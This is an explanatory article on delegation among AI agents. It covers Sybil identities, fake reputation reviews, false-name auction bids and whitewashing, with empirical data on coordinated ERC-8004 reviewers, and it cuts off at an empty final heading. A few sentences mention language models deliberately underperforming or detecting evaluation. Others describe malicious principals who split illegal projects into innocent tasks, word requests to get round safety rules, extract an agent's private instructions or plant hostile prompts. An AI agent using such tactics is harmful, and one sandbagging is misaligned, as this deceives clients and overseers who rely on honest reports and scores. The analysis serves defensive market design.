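# Delegation Risks Among AI Agents: Sybil Identities, Malicious Delegates and Monitoring of Contracts

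## Delegation between AI agents and the points at which it fails

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model plans a step towards a goal, takes that step with software tools, observes the result and plans the next one. Companies use such agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, which may belong to a different company or to a stranger. Delegating a task means passing it on together with the authority to carry it out and the responsibility for the result.

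The principal is the person or agent that hands over a task, and the delegate is the agent that accepts it. If the delegate passes on part of the task, the agent that takes that part is a sub-delegate. The sequence from the first request to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain. Each agent has an owner, the person or organisation that controls it and is responsible for it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more fully, as a series of decisions about who gets a task. These include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, a clear statement of roles and limits, and some means for the parties to establish trust. Most of this is absent when a program calls a subroutine, a block of code that does one fixed thing such as sorting a list. The programmer picked the subroutine and can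 usually inspect or test it, and it has no interests that might conflict with the caller's. The difference is partly one of degree. The paper reserves the word delegation for tasks above some basic level of complexity, and adds that small, safe, short tasks may not be worth delegating formally, because the negotiation, the contract and the check can take more effort than the task justifies.

### A $100 job from search to payment

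Suppose a retailer's agent, A, holds 2,000 customer records full of duplicates, misspelt names and old addresses. A could clean the records itself, or pass them to another of the retailer's agents, an outside agent it has used before, or an outside agent it has never dealt with. In this example, A passes them to an outside agent it has never dealt with.

A searches a registry, a public list used to find and check agents. Several agents there offer data cleaning. A compares their prices, self-descriptions and reputation scores (numbers that summarize other parties' reports on an agent's past work) and chooses agent B, which asks $100. The two agree a contract that sets out the task, the limits on B's use of the data, the evidence B must hand in, the payment and the penalties. Software can check at least part of this contract. B receives access to the records and starts work. It has no postal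 database, so it passes the address look-ups to agent C and pays C out of its fee. C returns the addresses, B merges them into the file and delivers it, and A checks the file and releases the $100.

The job scores badly on several of the properties by which Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks, even though it looks like routine clerical work. Its verifiability is low because A can easily count the remaining duplicates but needs C's source, or an equally good one, to know whether a corrected address is right. A pays five cents a record, and checking each record could cost more than that. Its reversibility is also limited, since A can restore the old file from a backup but cannot take back a customer list that B has copied. B also has to see personal data to do the job.

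C makes things harder because A has no contract with it and may not know it exists. B may prefer to keep C secret from A. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts. If C's addresses are wrong and parcels go astray, A claims against B, which cannot excuse itself by blaming C but can claim against C in turn.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call A's difficulty the principal-agent problem. A pays B to act for it, but B's interests may differ from A's, and B knows things that A does not. Before hiring B, A faces hidden information, which leads to adverse selection. B's owner knows how good B's work is and who wrote its reviews, while A has only claims to go by. After hiring B, A faces hidden action, which leads to moral hazard. B may work carelessly or use the customer records for other purposes, and A sees little besides the finished file.

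Tomašev and colleagues grant that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. An agent can still serve its principal badly, because its developers rewarded the wrong thing in training or because it found a loophole that earns a high score without doing the job. The paper also cites controlled tests in which language models deliberately underperformed or detected that they were being evaluated. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to change once agents act for many different people and firms, since B may then pursue goals that A knows nothing about. If B returns 2,000 tidy records and 300 of the addresses are invented, A cannot easily tell whether B's owner told it to economize, the model took a shortcut, or B was not capable of the work, even though the remedy depends on the cause.

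Delegation can fail because A is deceived about who it is dealing with. B's good reviews, and the rival offers that made $100 look cheap, may come from identities that B's own owner controls. These are Sybil identities, which a single owner or agent presents as independent parties. Delegation can also fail because of what the delegate does with the task. B may sell the customer list, or make up addresses to avoid paying C's fee. A breach, meaning an act or omission that violates a term of the contract, may go unnoticed or have no consequences for the delegate. To notice a breach, A needs a monitor, which is a program, model or person that compares what B does with what the contract requires.

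Hidden action explains why A might miss a breach, but even a breach that A has proved might go unpunished because B can change its identity. A firm can dismiss an employee or sue a supplier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, observes that agents' identities are transient and that such deterrents do not apply to them. B's owner still has money and a legal address, so A could penalise the owner if it can find them. If it cannot, B may return under a new name, without its bad record.

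How serious these failures are depends on who governs the agents, and Reid and colleagues classify deployments on that basis. If one organisation runs A, B and C, it decides what each may do and can impose controls on the whole system. If A and B belong to different firms in the same marketplace, both agents are subject to its rules, but neither firm controls the other's agent. On the open internet, no authority governs both agents, so distrust is the sensible default. The retailer may find the cheapest data cleaner there, but it has the fewest ways to make that agent do what it agreed to do.

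### From cooperating machines to strangers

The routine of announcing a task, collecting bids and awarding a contract is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described it as a way for networked computers to share work. A computer with a task to give away, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement with four main parts: who may bid, a brief description of the task, the information a bid must contain, and the deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner, now called the contractor, sends back interim or final reports. The manager may terminate the contract at any time. A contractor may also split its task and put the pieces out to bid, which makes it a manager too, just as B is C's manager.

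Smith's worked example was a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A manager asks for machines in a given area that have sensors. One machine replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and the manager awards it a contract to use two of them without checking the list.

This was safe because every machine was there to solve the same problem. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines the field as the *cooperative* solution of problems by a loosely coupled collection of problem solvers. Smith planned for machines that broke down. The manager would detect the failure and announce the contract again. He also considered it an advantage that a new machine could join without first telling the others. When the machines belong to strangers who work for money, this lets one owner join under many identities. A selfish bidder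 also has reason to bid for everything and then carry out only the contracts that pay best. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser addressed that weakness with an extension that makes contractors pay a penalty for contracts they fail to carry out.

### What today's protocols settle and leave open

Engineers have now standardised many of the messages that A, B and C would exchange. They have standardised much less of the trust.

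The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an agent connects to tools and data sources, but not how it should deal with another agent that has its own owner and aims. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026, defines how agents describe themselves, accept tasks and report progress. It does not ensure that the descriptions are true or that the work is good.

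A2A matters most here because it is the protocol A would use to hire B. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes four main objects: the agent card, a file stating what an agent can do and how to reach it; the task, which has a number and a current state; the messages; and the artifact, which is the finished product. The designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. A sees B's card, the task number and states such as "working" or "completed", but not B's tools, model or plan. B itself reports that the task is "completed", and it may use C without this showing in anything A receives. Access to the task is better protected. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source agent infrastructure project, the specification requires an authorisation check on every operation, so a stranger who learns the task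 number should not be able to read or cancel the task.

The sources disagree somewhat about identity. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes signed agent cards as a form of identity verification. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare argues more carefully and convincingly that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, but that A must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. He adds that A2A has no standard registry, no fixed meaning for the skills listed on a card, and no means of settling payment.

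The x402 protocol handles how money moves but does not determine whether the delegate earned it. Drafts of the ERC-8004 standard treat x402 as a separate layer and suggest that reviewers attach proof of payment to their reviews. This proof gives the sending address, the receiving address and the transaction, but one owner can hold both addresses.

ERC-8004 specifies where agents on Ethereum-type blockchains can publish identities, reviews and the results of outside checks, but it does not establish whether the reviewers are independent or the advertised abilities real. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote the first draft, *ERC-8004*, because they thought A2A assumed that the two agents trusted each other. Their design has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number that leads to its description, the reputation registry handles feedback from clients, and the validation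 registry records the verdicts of checkers, who might, for example, run the job again. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, let a client review an agent only if that agent had authorised it beforehand, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. By May 2026 the rule was looser. According to Quicknode (2026), a blockchain service provider, any wallet may now submit a review unless it belongs to the agent's owner or an approved operator, and the services that index the reviews are responsible for resisting Sybil identities. Researchers have since found large numbers of coordinated false reviewers on ERC-8004.

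How often agents hire strangers is less clear. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A and lists production uses, including a Huawei phone assistant that hands long tasks to the agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. Both accounts can be true, because the foundation's examples are largely of named companies that have arranged to work together, and the consultations covered only a selection of firms. The foundation also has an interest in showing adoption. In ordinary business, agents probably still rarely hire agents they don't know.

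### Malicious delegates, malicious principals and attacks on the whole market

Tomašev and colleagues sort the threats by where the attack comes from. A malicious delegate accepts a task in order to do harm, for example by stealing the data, corrupting the result or tricking the program that checks it.

B also has reason to be wary of A, though a malicious principal is easier to overlook because people usually worry about harm to the principal. The customer records may be stolen, and cleaning them may be one step in a fraud. An attacker can divide an illegal project into tasks that look so innocent that no single delegate could recognise the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues regard this as hard to detect because the intent often becomes clear only when the results are combined. A might also send harmless jobs to find B's weak points, word a task to get round B's safety rules, or question B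 repeatedly until it can reconstruct B's private instructions. Or A might receive a good file and report a failure to lower a competitor's score. This last attack is hard for any reputation system to handle, because a saboteur's complaint can look exactly like one from a client whom B really cheated.

Other threats affect the market as a whole. They include Sybil identities and collusion, in which agents fix prices or shut out a rival. They also include traps, which are instructions planted in web pages or documents to take control of the agents that read them, and prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Attackers may also exploit faults in the software that holds and releases payments. Even without an attacker, A, B and the checking program may all overlook the same wrong address if they run on the same underlying model.

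The classes overlap. An owner who invents forty satisfied clients for B and then sells the retailer's data is both a malicious delegate and an attacker on the market. The unpunished breach has no class of its own. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a matter of monitoring, verification and dispute resolution, and propose, among other things, that the delegate put up money before it begins. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments. It is useful as a list of what could go wrong between A, B and C, but it does not measure how often each attack happens or how much any of the defences would reduce the damage.

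## How Sybil identities defeat reputation scores, votes and auctions

Several of A's safeguards depend on counting other parties. B's reputation score seems reliable if forty clients contributed to it, $100 seems a fair price if five other sellers asked for more, and a corrected address seems right if three delegates return the same one. These judgments assume that different names belong to different parties. If names are easy to create, one owner can pose as the forty clients, the five sellers or the three delegates.

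### Why A cannot count parties by counting names

Douceur (2002) named the problem in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers store files and do calculations for one another. Many such networks copied a file to several machines in case one lost or corrupted it. Others split private data among several machines so that no single one held it all. Both precautions fail if one party runs all of those machines.

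In Douceur's model, parties communicate over a shared network. Correct parties follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. Parties observe each other only through messages, and an identity is anything that persists from one message to the next. A cryptographic key works well as an identity because only its holder can sign with it, but the holder can generate a thousand more.

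The assumptions favor the defender. Every message arrives within a fixed time, no attacker can block the network, and nobody can break the cryptography. If A cannot tell parties apart under these conditions, it is unlikely to do so on a real network.

To learn that B and D are separate parties, A could ask a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on other identities to vouch for them. Douceur leaves out the authority and examines the other two methods.

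A test must be a task that two separate parties can complete but one party posing as both cannot. A might send every identity a computational puzzle with a time limit. It picks a random number and asks for two more numbers that, when combined with the first and put through a scrambling function, give a result ending in a long run of zeros. Those numbers can be found only by trial and error, but A can check the answer in one step. A could also ask each identity to store a large random file, or accept only replies that arrive within a short interval.

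These tests have two weaknesses. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest party, so an owner with 200 times that party's computing power can pass as 200 parties. A must also test everyone at the same moment. If it tests B on Monday and D on Tuesday, one computer can solve both puzzles and keep solving more under new names for as long as A accepts newcomers. Storage tests partly avoid this second weakness because A can keep asking for excerpts from the files it sent out, but an honest agent would then have to give up most of its disk to A's test data.

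Vouching lets an owner gain more identities than its resources would otherwise allow. Suppose an agent accepts any newcomer for whom five accepted identities vouch. An owner who gets five identities past the resource test can then add as many more as it likes. Even an owner with the resources for only one identity can gain several if the honest parties run their tests at different times. It presents a different name to each group of five testers, and each group vouches for the name it tested. With 100 honest parties, the owner gets 20 names.

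The tests would therefore work only if all parties had nearly equal resources, if everyone tested everyone at the same time, and if the number of parties required to vouch for an identity exceeded the number of faulty parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The first seems especially unlikely to hold for AI agents, whose owners range from hobbyists to companies with their own data centres.

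The result does not rule out identification by an authority, which may be implicit. Douceur's example is a storage network that derived each machine's identity from its internet address. The network relied on the body that allocates those addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for them threatened to remove the protection even if the network itself did not change. A registry that accepts one agent per web domain would rely on domain sellers in the same way, and one owner can buy many domains. The result also does not apply to suppliers whom the retailer knows by other means. If the retailer's staff have visited the offices of B and D, A does not need a puzzle to tell them apart.

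### Votes and repeated work

Suppose A sends the same address look-up to three delegates and accepts the answer that at least two of them return. This works well against honest mistakes, because careless delegates are unlikely to return the same wrong street. But if two of the delegates are Sybil identities run by one operator, the operator can have both return the same wrong street, and A will accept it.

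Suppose one hostile owner holds a share s of the identities in a large pool, and A draws its three delegates from that pool at random. The chance that exactly two are Sybil identities is 3s²(1−s), since any one of the three may be the honest one. The chance that all three are Sybil identities is s³. The owner therefore controls the majority with probability 3s²(1−s) + s³. The table gives the probability of majority control for panels of three and five in a market with 40 honest agents.

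| Sybil identities added to 40 honest ones | Share s | Sybil majority among 3 | Sybil majority among 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Repetition helps only while honest identities outnumber false ones. When 20% of identities are false, hiring three delegates instead of one halves A's risk. At 50% it makes no difference, and at 80% A would do better to hire only one. If all three delegates are false identities, their owner also collects three fees for work that it does once or not at all.

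A will seldom pick at random. It will probably prefer agents with high scores and low prices, so an owner who can manipulate scores and prices has a better chance of having one of its agents picked than the formula gives. That chance then depends on the owner's share of the agents near the top of A's list, which may be far higher than its share of the registry.

Douceur quantifies the same danger. If a system can tolerate a certain fraction of faulty identities, and each faulty party can present g identities, then the fraction of faulty parties it can tolerate is g times smaller. If each hostile party had 20 identities, a voting scheme that still works when a third of the identities are hostile would fail once about one party in sixty was hostile. The same arithmetic applies to any panel that a market draws from its own members, including one that decides disputes.

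Splitting the job to protect privacy fails for the same reason. A could cut the 2,000 records into ten packets of 200 and send each to a different delegate, so that no one sees the whole customer list. If half the pool belongs to one owner, that owner receives 1,000 records on average.

### Praise, smears and the limits of public scores

An owner has more ways to manipulate a reputation score than a vote, because the owner can invent clients as well as delegates. Suppose B has ten honest reviews that average three stars out of five. Its owner creates 40 false clients, has each of them hire B for a trivial job, and posts 40 five-star reviews. The average rises to 4.6. The payments go from one of the owner's accounts to another, so the only real cost is creating the clients and recording the reviews. On a public blockchain, anyone can look up that cost.

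The false clients can also attack competitors. If agent D has 20 honest reviews that average 4.5 stars, ten false one-star reviews lower its average to about 3.3. D would have trouble proving these reviews false, as it would with any malicious principal's complaint.

A reputation system can give more weight to reviewers who themselves have good reputations, as Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages when ranking web pages. The false clients can respond by praising one another, which leaves open whether a better weighting would defeat them.

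Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybilproof, except for functions that give every agent the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of reviews, so renaming the agents doesn't change any agent's score. It is Sybilproof if no agent can improve its standing by creating extra identities. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, a study of reputation among AI agents, point out that PageRank-style scores are symmetric.

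To see how the proof works, consider a market of fifty agents in which D has the highest score and B one of the lowest. B's owner creates fifty false identities, one for each agent, and has them review one another exactly as the real agents did. The record now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of reviews, so it must give D and D's copy the same score. B's owner therefore controls an identity that shares first place, regardless of the quality of B's own work.

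An attacker may not need to copy a whole market, which would be laborious if it had a million members. Loiseau's (2016) university lecture slides, *Network Economics*, give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can prevent every agent from improving its rank even if each may add only one identity. However, the theorem shows only that a profitable attack exists in some market, not that every attack is easy, and it covers only scores computed from the reviews themselves. If a registry also records who owns each identity, or charges for each one, it has information that the owner cannot copy so easily.

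Another defense is to change the scoring rule so that it is no longer symmetric. Instead of using one public score for B, A computes its own, starting from parties it already trusts. The copying attack then fails because the attacker can duplicate everyone in the market and still not produce an agent that A trusted beforehand.

One such method, max-flow, treats trust as a flow through a network. Suppose A trusts a former supplier, D, up to 5 units, and D trusts B up to 2. A's score for B is the most trust that can flow from A to B, which is 2. B's owner may create a hundred identities that trust one another without limit, but none can score more than 2 because all trust from A must reach them through the link from D to B. Loiseau lists max-flow as proof against inflated scores but not against changes in rank. B can still overtake a competitor, E, by withdrawing its recommendation of E. If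 E scores 3 and 2 of those units flow through B, the withdrawal lowers E's score to 1, below B's 2.

A method called PathRank closes this gap by scoring each agent by the shortest path of trust from A, where weaker trust counts as a longer step. B can worsen E's score only if A's shortest path to E runs through B. In that case B is closer to A and already ranks above E, so harming E doesn't improve B's rank.

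These methods don't work for a new retailer that trusts nobody yet, and they give an honest newcomer a score of zero if nobody recommends it. They also don't tell A how many parties it is dealing with. In the example above, none of B's hundred identities can score more than 2, but all hundred can score 2, so if A hires three of them to check one another, B can rig the result, as in the earlier vote. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), which studies networks whose members do work for one another, argues that resistance to strongly beneficial Sybil attacks takes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

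### Whitewashing

An owner can also use its identities one after another. For example, B can cheat a client and return under a new name. This is called whitewashing, and it requires no false clients or false reviews.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) models how easily replaced pseudonyms affect a market. Each round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record attached to each name.

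When names are permanent, a rule of cooperating with everyone except players who broke the rule in the previous round is enough to prevent cheating. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

In theory, collective punishment would deter cheating. If everyone agrees to cheat forever after anyone's first offence, nobody dares to commit one. But a single accidental offence or one malicious player then destroys the market, and in a large market somebody cheats by accident in almost every round.

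The solution that still works when players make mistakes is to impose dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players are allowed to cheat them part of the time. This makes being a newcomer so unattractive that no established player wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick found such dues in real markets. Sellers on eBay made new buyers wait for their cheques to clear, and when people traded cards for the game Magic by post, the one without a reputation had to send his cards first.

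The dues reduce the average gain per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when α is 0.1 and about 11% when it is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does appreciably better, at least for values of α below 0.3. Honest newcomers bear much of this loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. The loss should be larger among AI agents if their names come and go faster than those of human traders.

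The proof also shows that, in this model, starting new agents on small, harmless jobs is less efficient than dues that go to established players, because small jobs waste some of the benefit of cooperation while dues only move it from one player to another.

In the retailer's market, dues might be a discount. Suppose an unknown agent must clean records for $80 instead of $100 until it has finished ten jobs. A new name then costs B's owner $200 in lost income. If the customer list sells for $500, whitewashing is still profitable. The discount would have to last for more than 25 jobs to deter the theft, and every honest new agent would have to accept it too. An entry fee for each name raises a similar problem, since a fee that deters a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest newcomer.

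Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record is accurate and that each player uses one name at a time. Sybil identities violate both assumptions. B's owner can keep several names in reserve and use false clients to "hire" them at a discount, so that it pays the dues to itself. The owner then loses very little during the waiting period, while an honest newcomer pays the dues in full.

Even an accurate record can help a bad agent if the market draws the wrong conclusion from it. Xia and Wang studied scores based on jobs whose results a program had verified, which leaves no room for false reviews. Agents are good at different things, so it makes sense to keep a separate score for each skill. Since most agents have few jobs on record in any one skill, it also seems sensible to borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight, β. The score for address look-ups is then

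(successes in look-ups + β × successes in related skills) ÷ (look-ups done + β × related jobs done).

For an agent that has never done a look-up, the first term in each bracket is zero, so β cancels. If that agent has done one job removing duplicates, and did it perfectly, it scores 1.0 for look-ups, however small β is. An honest specialist that got 46 of 50 look-ups right, and has no other record, scores 0.92 and loses the job.

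In their experiments, an attacker of this kind raised the loss caused by choosing the wrong agent from 0 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that the market sends work to an agent with no competence instead of a perfect one. The formula shows why lowering β could not help. Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record limited the attack, but an attacker could get around the rule by paying for a little direct evidence. This is an attractive way for a whitewasher to re-enter the market, because it can build a new name's reputation on the cheapest jobs and use it to win the most valuable ones.

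### Auctions

Simply comparing bidders' price quotes instead of their reputations would not protect A, since B's owner can post the higher quotes itself.

More careful auction rules, of which the best known is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), try to make honest bidding the best strategy. When a buyer uses VCG to hire suppliers, it picks the combination of bids that gets the whole job done at the lowest total price. It then pays each winner what the cheapest way to do the job would have cost without that winner, minus the total of the other winners' bids. A bidder's own price affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so a bidder with one name gains nothing by misstating its costs.

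Suppose A divides the 2,000 records into two halves and invites bids for either half or both. An honest agent, H, bids its cost of $100 for both halves and will not do one half alone. The work would cost B's owner $60 per half, or $120 in all. If B's owner bids honestly under one name, H wins and receives $120, because that is what the job would have cost without H.

Now B's owner enters under two names, X and Y. X bids $0 for the first half of the job and Y bids $0 for the second, so together they win. If X had not bid, Y could not have done the job alone and A would have had to hire H for $100. X therefore receives $100 minus Y's bid of $0, or $100. The same calculation gives Y $100.

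| What B's owner does | Winner | A pays | Real cost of the work | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids $120 under one name | H | $120 | $100 | $0 |
| Bids $0 under one name | B's owner | $100 | $120 | −$20 |
| Bids $0 per half under two names | B's owner | $200 | $120 | $80 |

The owner earns $80 on a job that it would have lost by bidding honestly. A pays $80 more than it would have paid H, and the less efficient supplier does the work. As the middle row shows, lying under one name only loses money, so the gain depends on the second name. The trick works because VCG credits X and Y separately with saving A from the same $100 alternative. A cannot fix this by declaring that the job is worth at most $100 to it, because the rule would still compare each name separately with that $100.

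Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, analysed this kind of fraud in auctions where buyers may bid for combinations of goods. In their example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7, and another will pay 12 for the pair but nothing for one alone. The first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it splits its bid between two names, each name pays 5, so it gets both goods for 10. They describe false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out, because a second e-mail address is easy to get. The cheat also has no partner who might demand a share or reveal the scheme.

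They also proved that no auction of this type can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name every bidder's best strategy. Replacing VCG with another rule therefore does not solve the problem.

The proof uses an example to show that no rule can do both. Suppose one bidder wants the first good and values it at 10, another wants the second and values it at 10, and a third offers 12 for the pair. The two single-good bidders should win, since 20 is more than 12. The rule can't charge either of them much more than 2. If the first bidder valued its good at just over 2, it should still win, but it would refuse to pay more than that value. If the rule charged more to a bidder who bid 10, a bidder with that value would bid just over 2 instead.

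A single bidder who values each good at 10 could pose as those two bidders and get the pair for about 4. To remove the temptation, the rule must charge the bidder no more than about 4 when it uses one name. But that makes it profitable to overstate values under a single name. A bidder who values each good at only 5 should lose, because 10 is less than 12, yet by claiming to value each good at 10, it gets the pair for about 4.

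The theorem allows for exceptions in some markets. Yokoo and colleagues showed that VCG is safe from false names if adding a bidder brings less benefit when more bidders are already present. This condition holds, for example, when the seller offers identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. H's refusal to do half the job violates the condition in the retailer's auction, because neither X's bid nor Y's is useful to A without the other.

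Competition for the separate halves makes the fraud less profitable. If another honest agent offered to do the first half for $30, X would receive only $30, and the owner's profit would shrink from $80 to $10. If honest agents offered to do both halves at $30 each, X and Y would receive $60 between them for work that costs $120. A therefore runs less risk if it splits the job into pieces that many agents can do on their own, provided the bidders are not false names of one owner.

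## Evidence of Sybil identities among AI agents

Using false names can be advantageous in theory, but the retailer also needs to know how often it happens in practice. The evidence dates from 2026 and comes from very different settings. Researchers have analysed the reviewers on ERC-8004, a security firm has counted the owners behind the accounts on a social network for agents, and a government institute has caught an agent inventing a second person to vouch for its work.

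### Who reviews agents on ERC-8004

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every ERC-8004 registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch on each chain in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews. They also downloaded the agents' description files, measured the fees that reviewers paid, and looked for x402 payments. They found no working validation registry on any of the three chains, so A would have had only the reviews to rely on.

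Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. If A searched there for a data cleaner, it would have to discard most of the list before comparing scores.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing which wallet had sent each reviewer its first coins. A new wallet is empty, and its holder usually needs a few coins for the network fee before posting a review. If several reviewers traced back to the same first funder, directly or through one another, the researchers flagged them as a coordinated group. They also applied the rule across chains, so they grouped two reviewers first funded by the same wallet even if one was on BSC and the other on Base.

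| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of those agents with no valid review after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
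| Median fee for one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Fee for 1,000 reviews at the median | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

If A ignored every flagged review on Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents would have no score. On Ethereum, which has by far the fewest reviews, about five in six rated agents would keep at least one review.

The BSC percentages depend on very few wallets. The 59.2% represents 45 of 76 reviewers, and a single funder funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the chain's total. With so few reviewers, one busy operator can determine the figures for the whole market.

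### How reliable the Sybil label is

A shared first funder is good evidence that two wallets have the same owner, but not proof. If two strangers buy their first coins from the same exchange and withdraw them to new wallets, the exchange's payout wallet is the first funder of both, and the rule would treat them as one group. The same could happen to customers of a service that gives each new user a small starting balance. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding the ordinary wallets that exchanges use to pay customers. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be unrelated people, and nobody has checked the labels against known owners.

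The Ethereum figure seems the most exposed to this error. Flagged reviewers there averaged fewer than three reviews each, compared with about eleven for the others. People who try the system once and leave would produce this pattern, although throwaway wallets would too.

The rule can also miss real Sybil identities. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 reviewers to one operator who had funded them through a smart contract, a funding source the rule excludes. Each of the 80 wallets gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. An owner could also escape detection by funding each wallet from a different exchange.

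The flagged reviewers' behavior makes coordination more likely in the largest groups. The 20 wallets on BSC posted 6,295 reviews in their busiest 24 hours, and nearly three quarters of all their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder wrote 90 reviews of only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. Independent clients are unlikely to agree so closely.

The purpose of these groups is less clear. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews look like advertising. They reached 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and offered a service, and when such an agent also had other reviews, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 15.9 points. On BSC, flagged reviews lowered the scores of agents with both kinds of review by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base the median difference was close to zero. An owner promoting its own agents would not do it this way.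 Some flagged wallets may belong to automated rating services that work through the registry entry by entry, and many of the labels on Base reviews concern risk. Xiong and colleagues describe the pattern as automated seeding of reputations. But even a well-meaning rating service is one party, and A would be wrong to count its wallets as separate clients.

Other findings support the same conclusion without relying on the funding rule. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a description file when the study ended, so it is unclear what work the reviewers could have judged. On each chain, at least 98.7% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no payment of the type x402 uses during the whole period. Some of them may have used a free service or paid in another way, but most reviews give A no sign that the reviewer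 ever hired the agent. The exact Sybil shares are uncertain, but there is a much stronger case against using the raw scores to choose a delegate.

### What a false reputation costs

Posting one review from each of the forty false clients that B's owner invented earlier would cost about 11 cents in fees on Base, or $2.20 on Ethereum. A thousand reviews would cost $2.70 on Base or $55 on Ethereum. These figures exclude the cost of sending each new wallet its first coins. The owner can avoid part of that cost by reusing one wallet, because the registry accepts any number of reviews from the same reviewer. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

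The owner rarely needs a thousand. Suppose B has n reviews with an average of m on a scale that ends at 100, and its owner wants to raise the average to a target t. The number of perfect reviews it needs is

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up.

If B has ten reviews averaging 75, it needs 10 × 15 ÷ 10 = 15 perfect reviews to reach 90, which cost 4 cents on Base and 83 cents on Ethereum. Most real agents need fewer because they have few reviews to outweigh. Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect review would lift the median agent on each chain to 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents would need five or fewer.

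Those figures assume that scores stop at 100, but the registry accepts almost any number, and its built-in summary is a plain average. B's owner could therefore post one review with a score of 240, and the average of all eleven would be 90. The same weakness allows sabotage. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

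The open scale lets developers use the same field for star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars, with a tag to indicate which one. But the tags have no fixed meaning. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people score out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 5 may be the best possible mark or a terrible one. Even an honest record can mislead A if A averages these numbers.

The sums at stake were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. Seventy cents is 259 times the fee for a review, but few owners would run a fraud for so little. The researchers did not establish whether false reviews had cost any client money. The risk would grow if people used the same registry for $100 jobs, because the reward for fraud would rise while the fee stayed the same.

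### Proposed repairs to the registry

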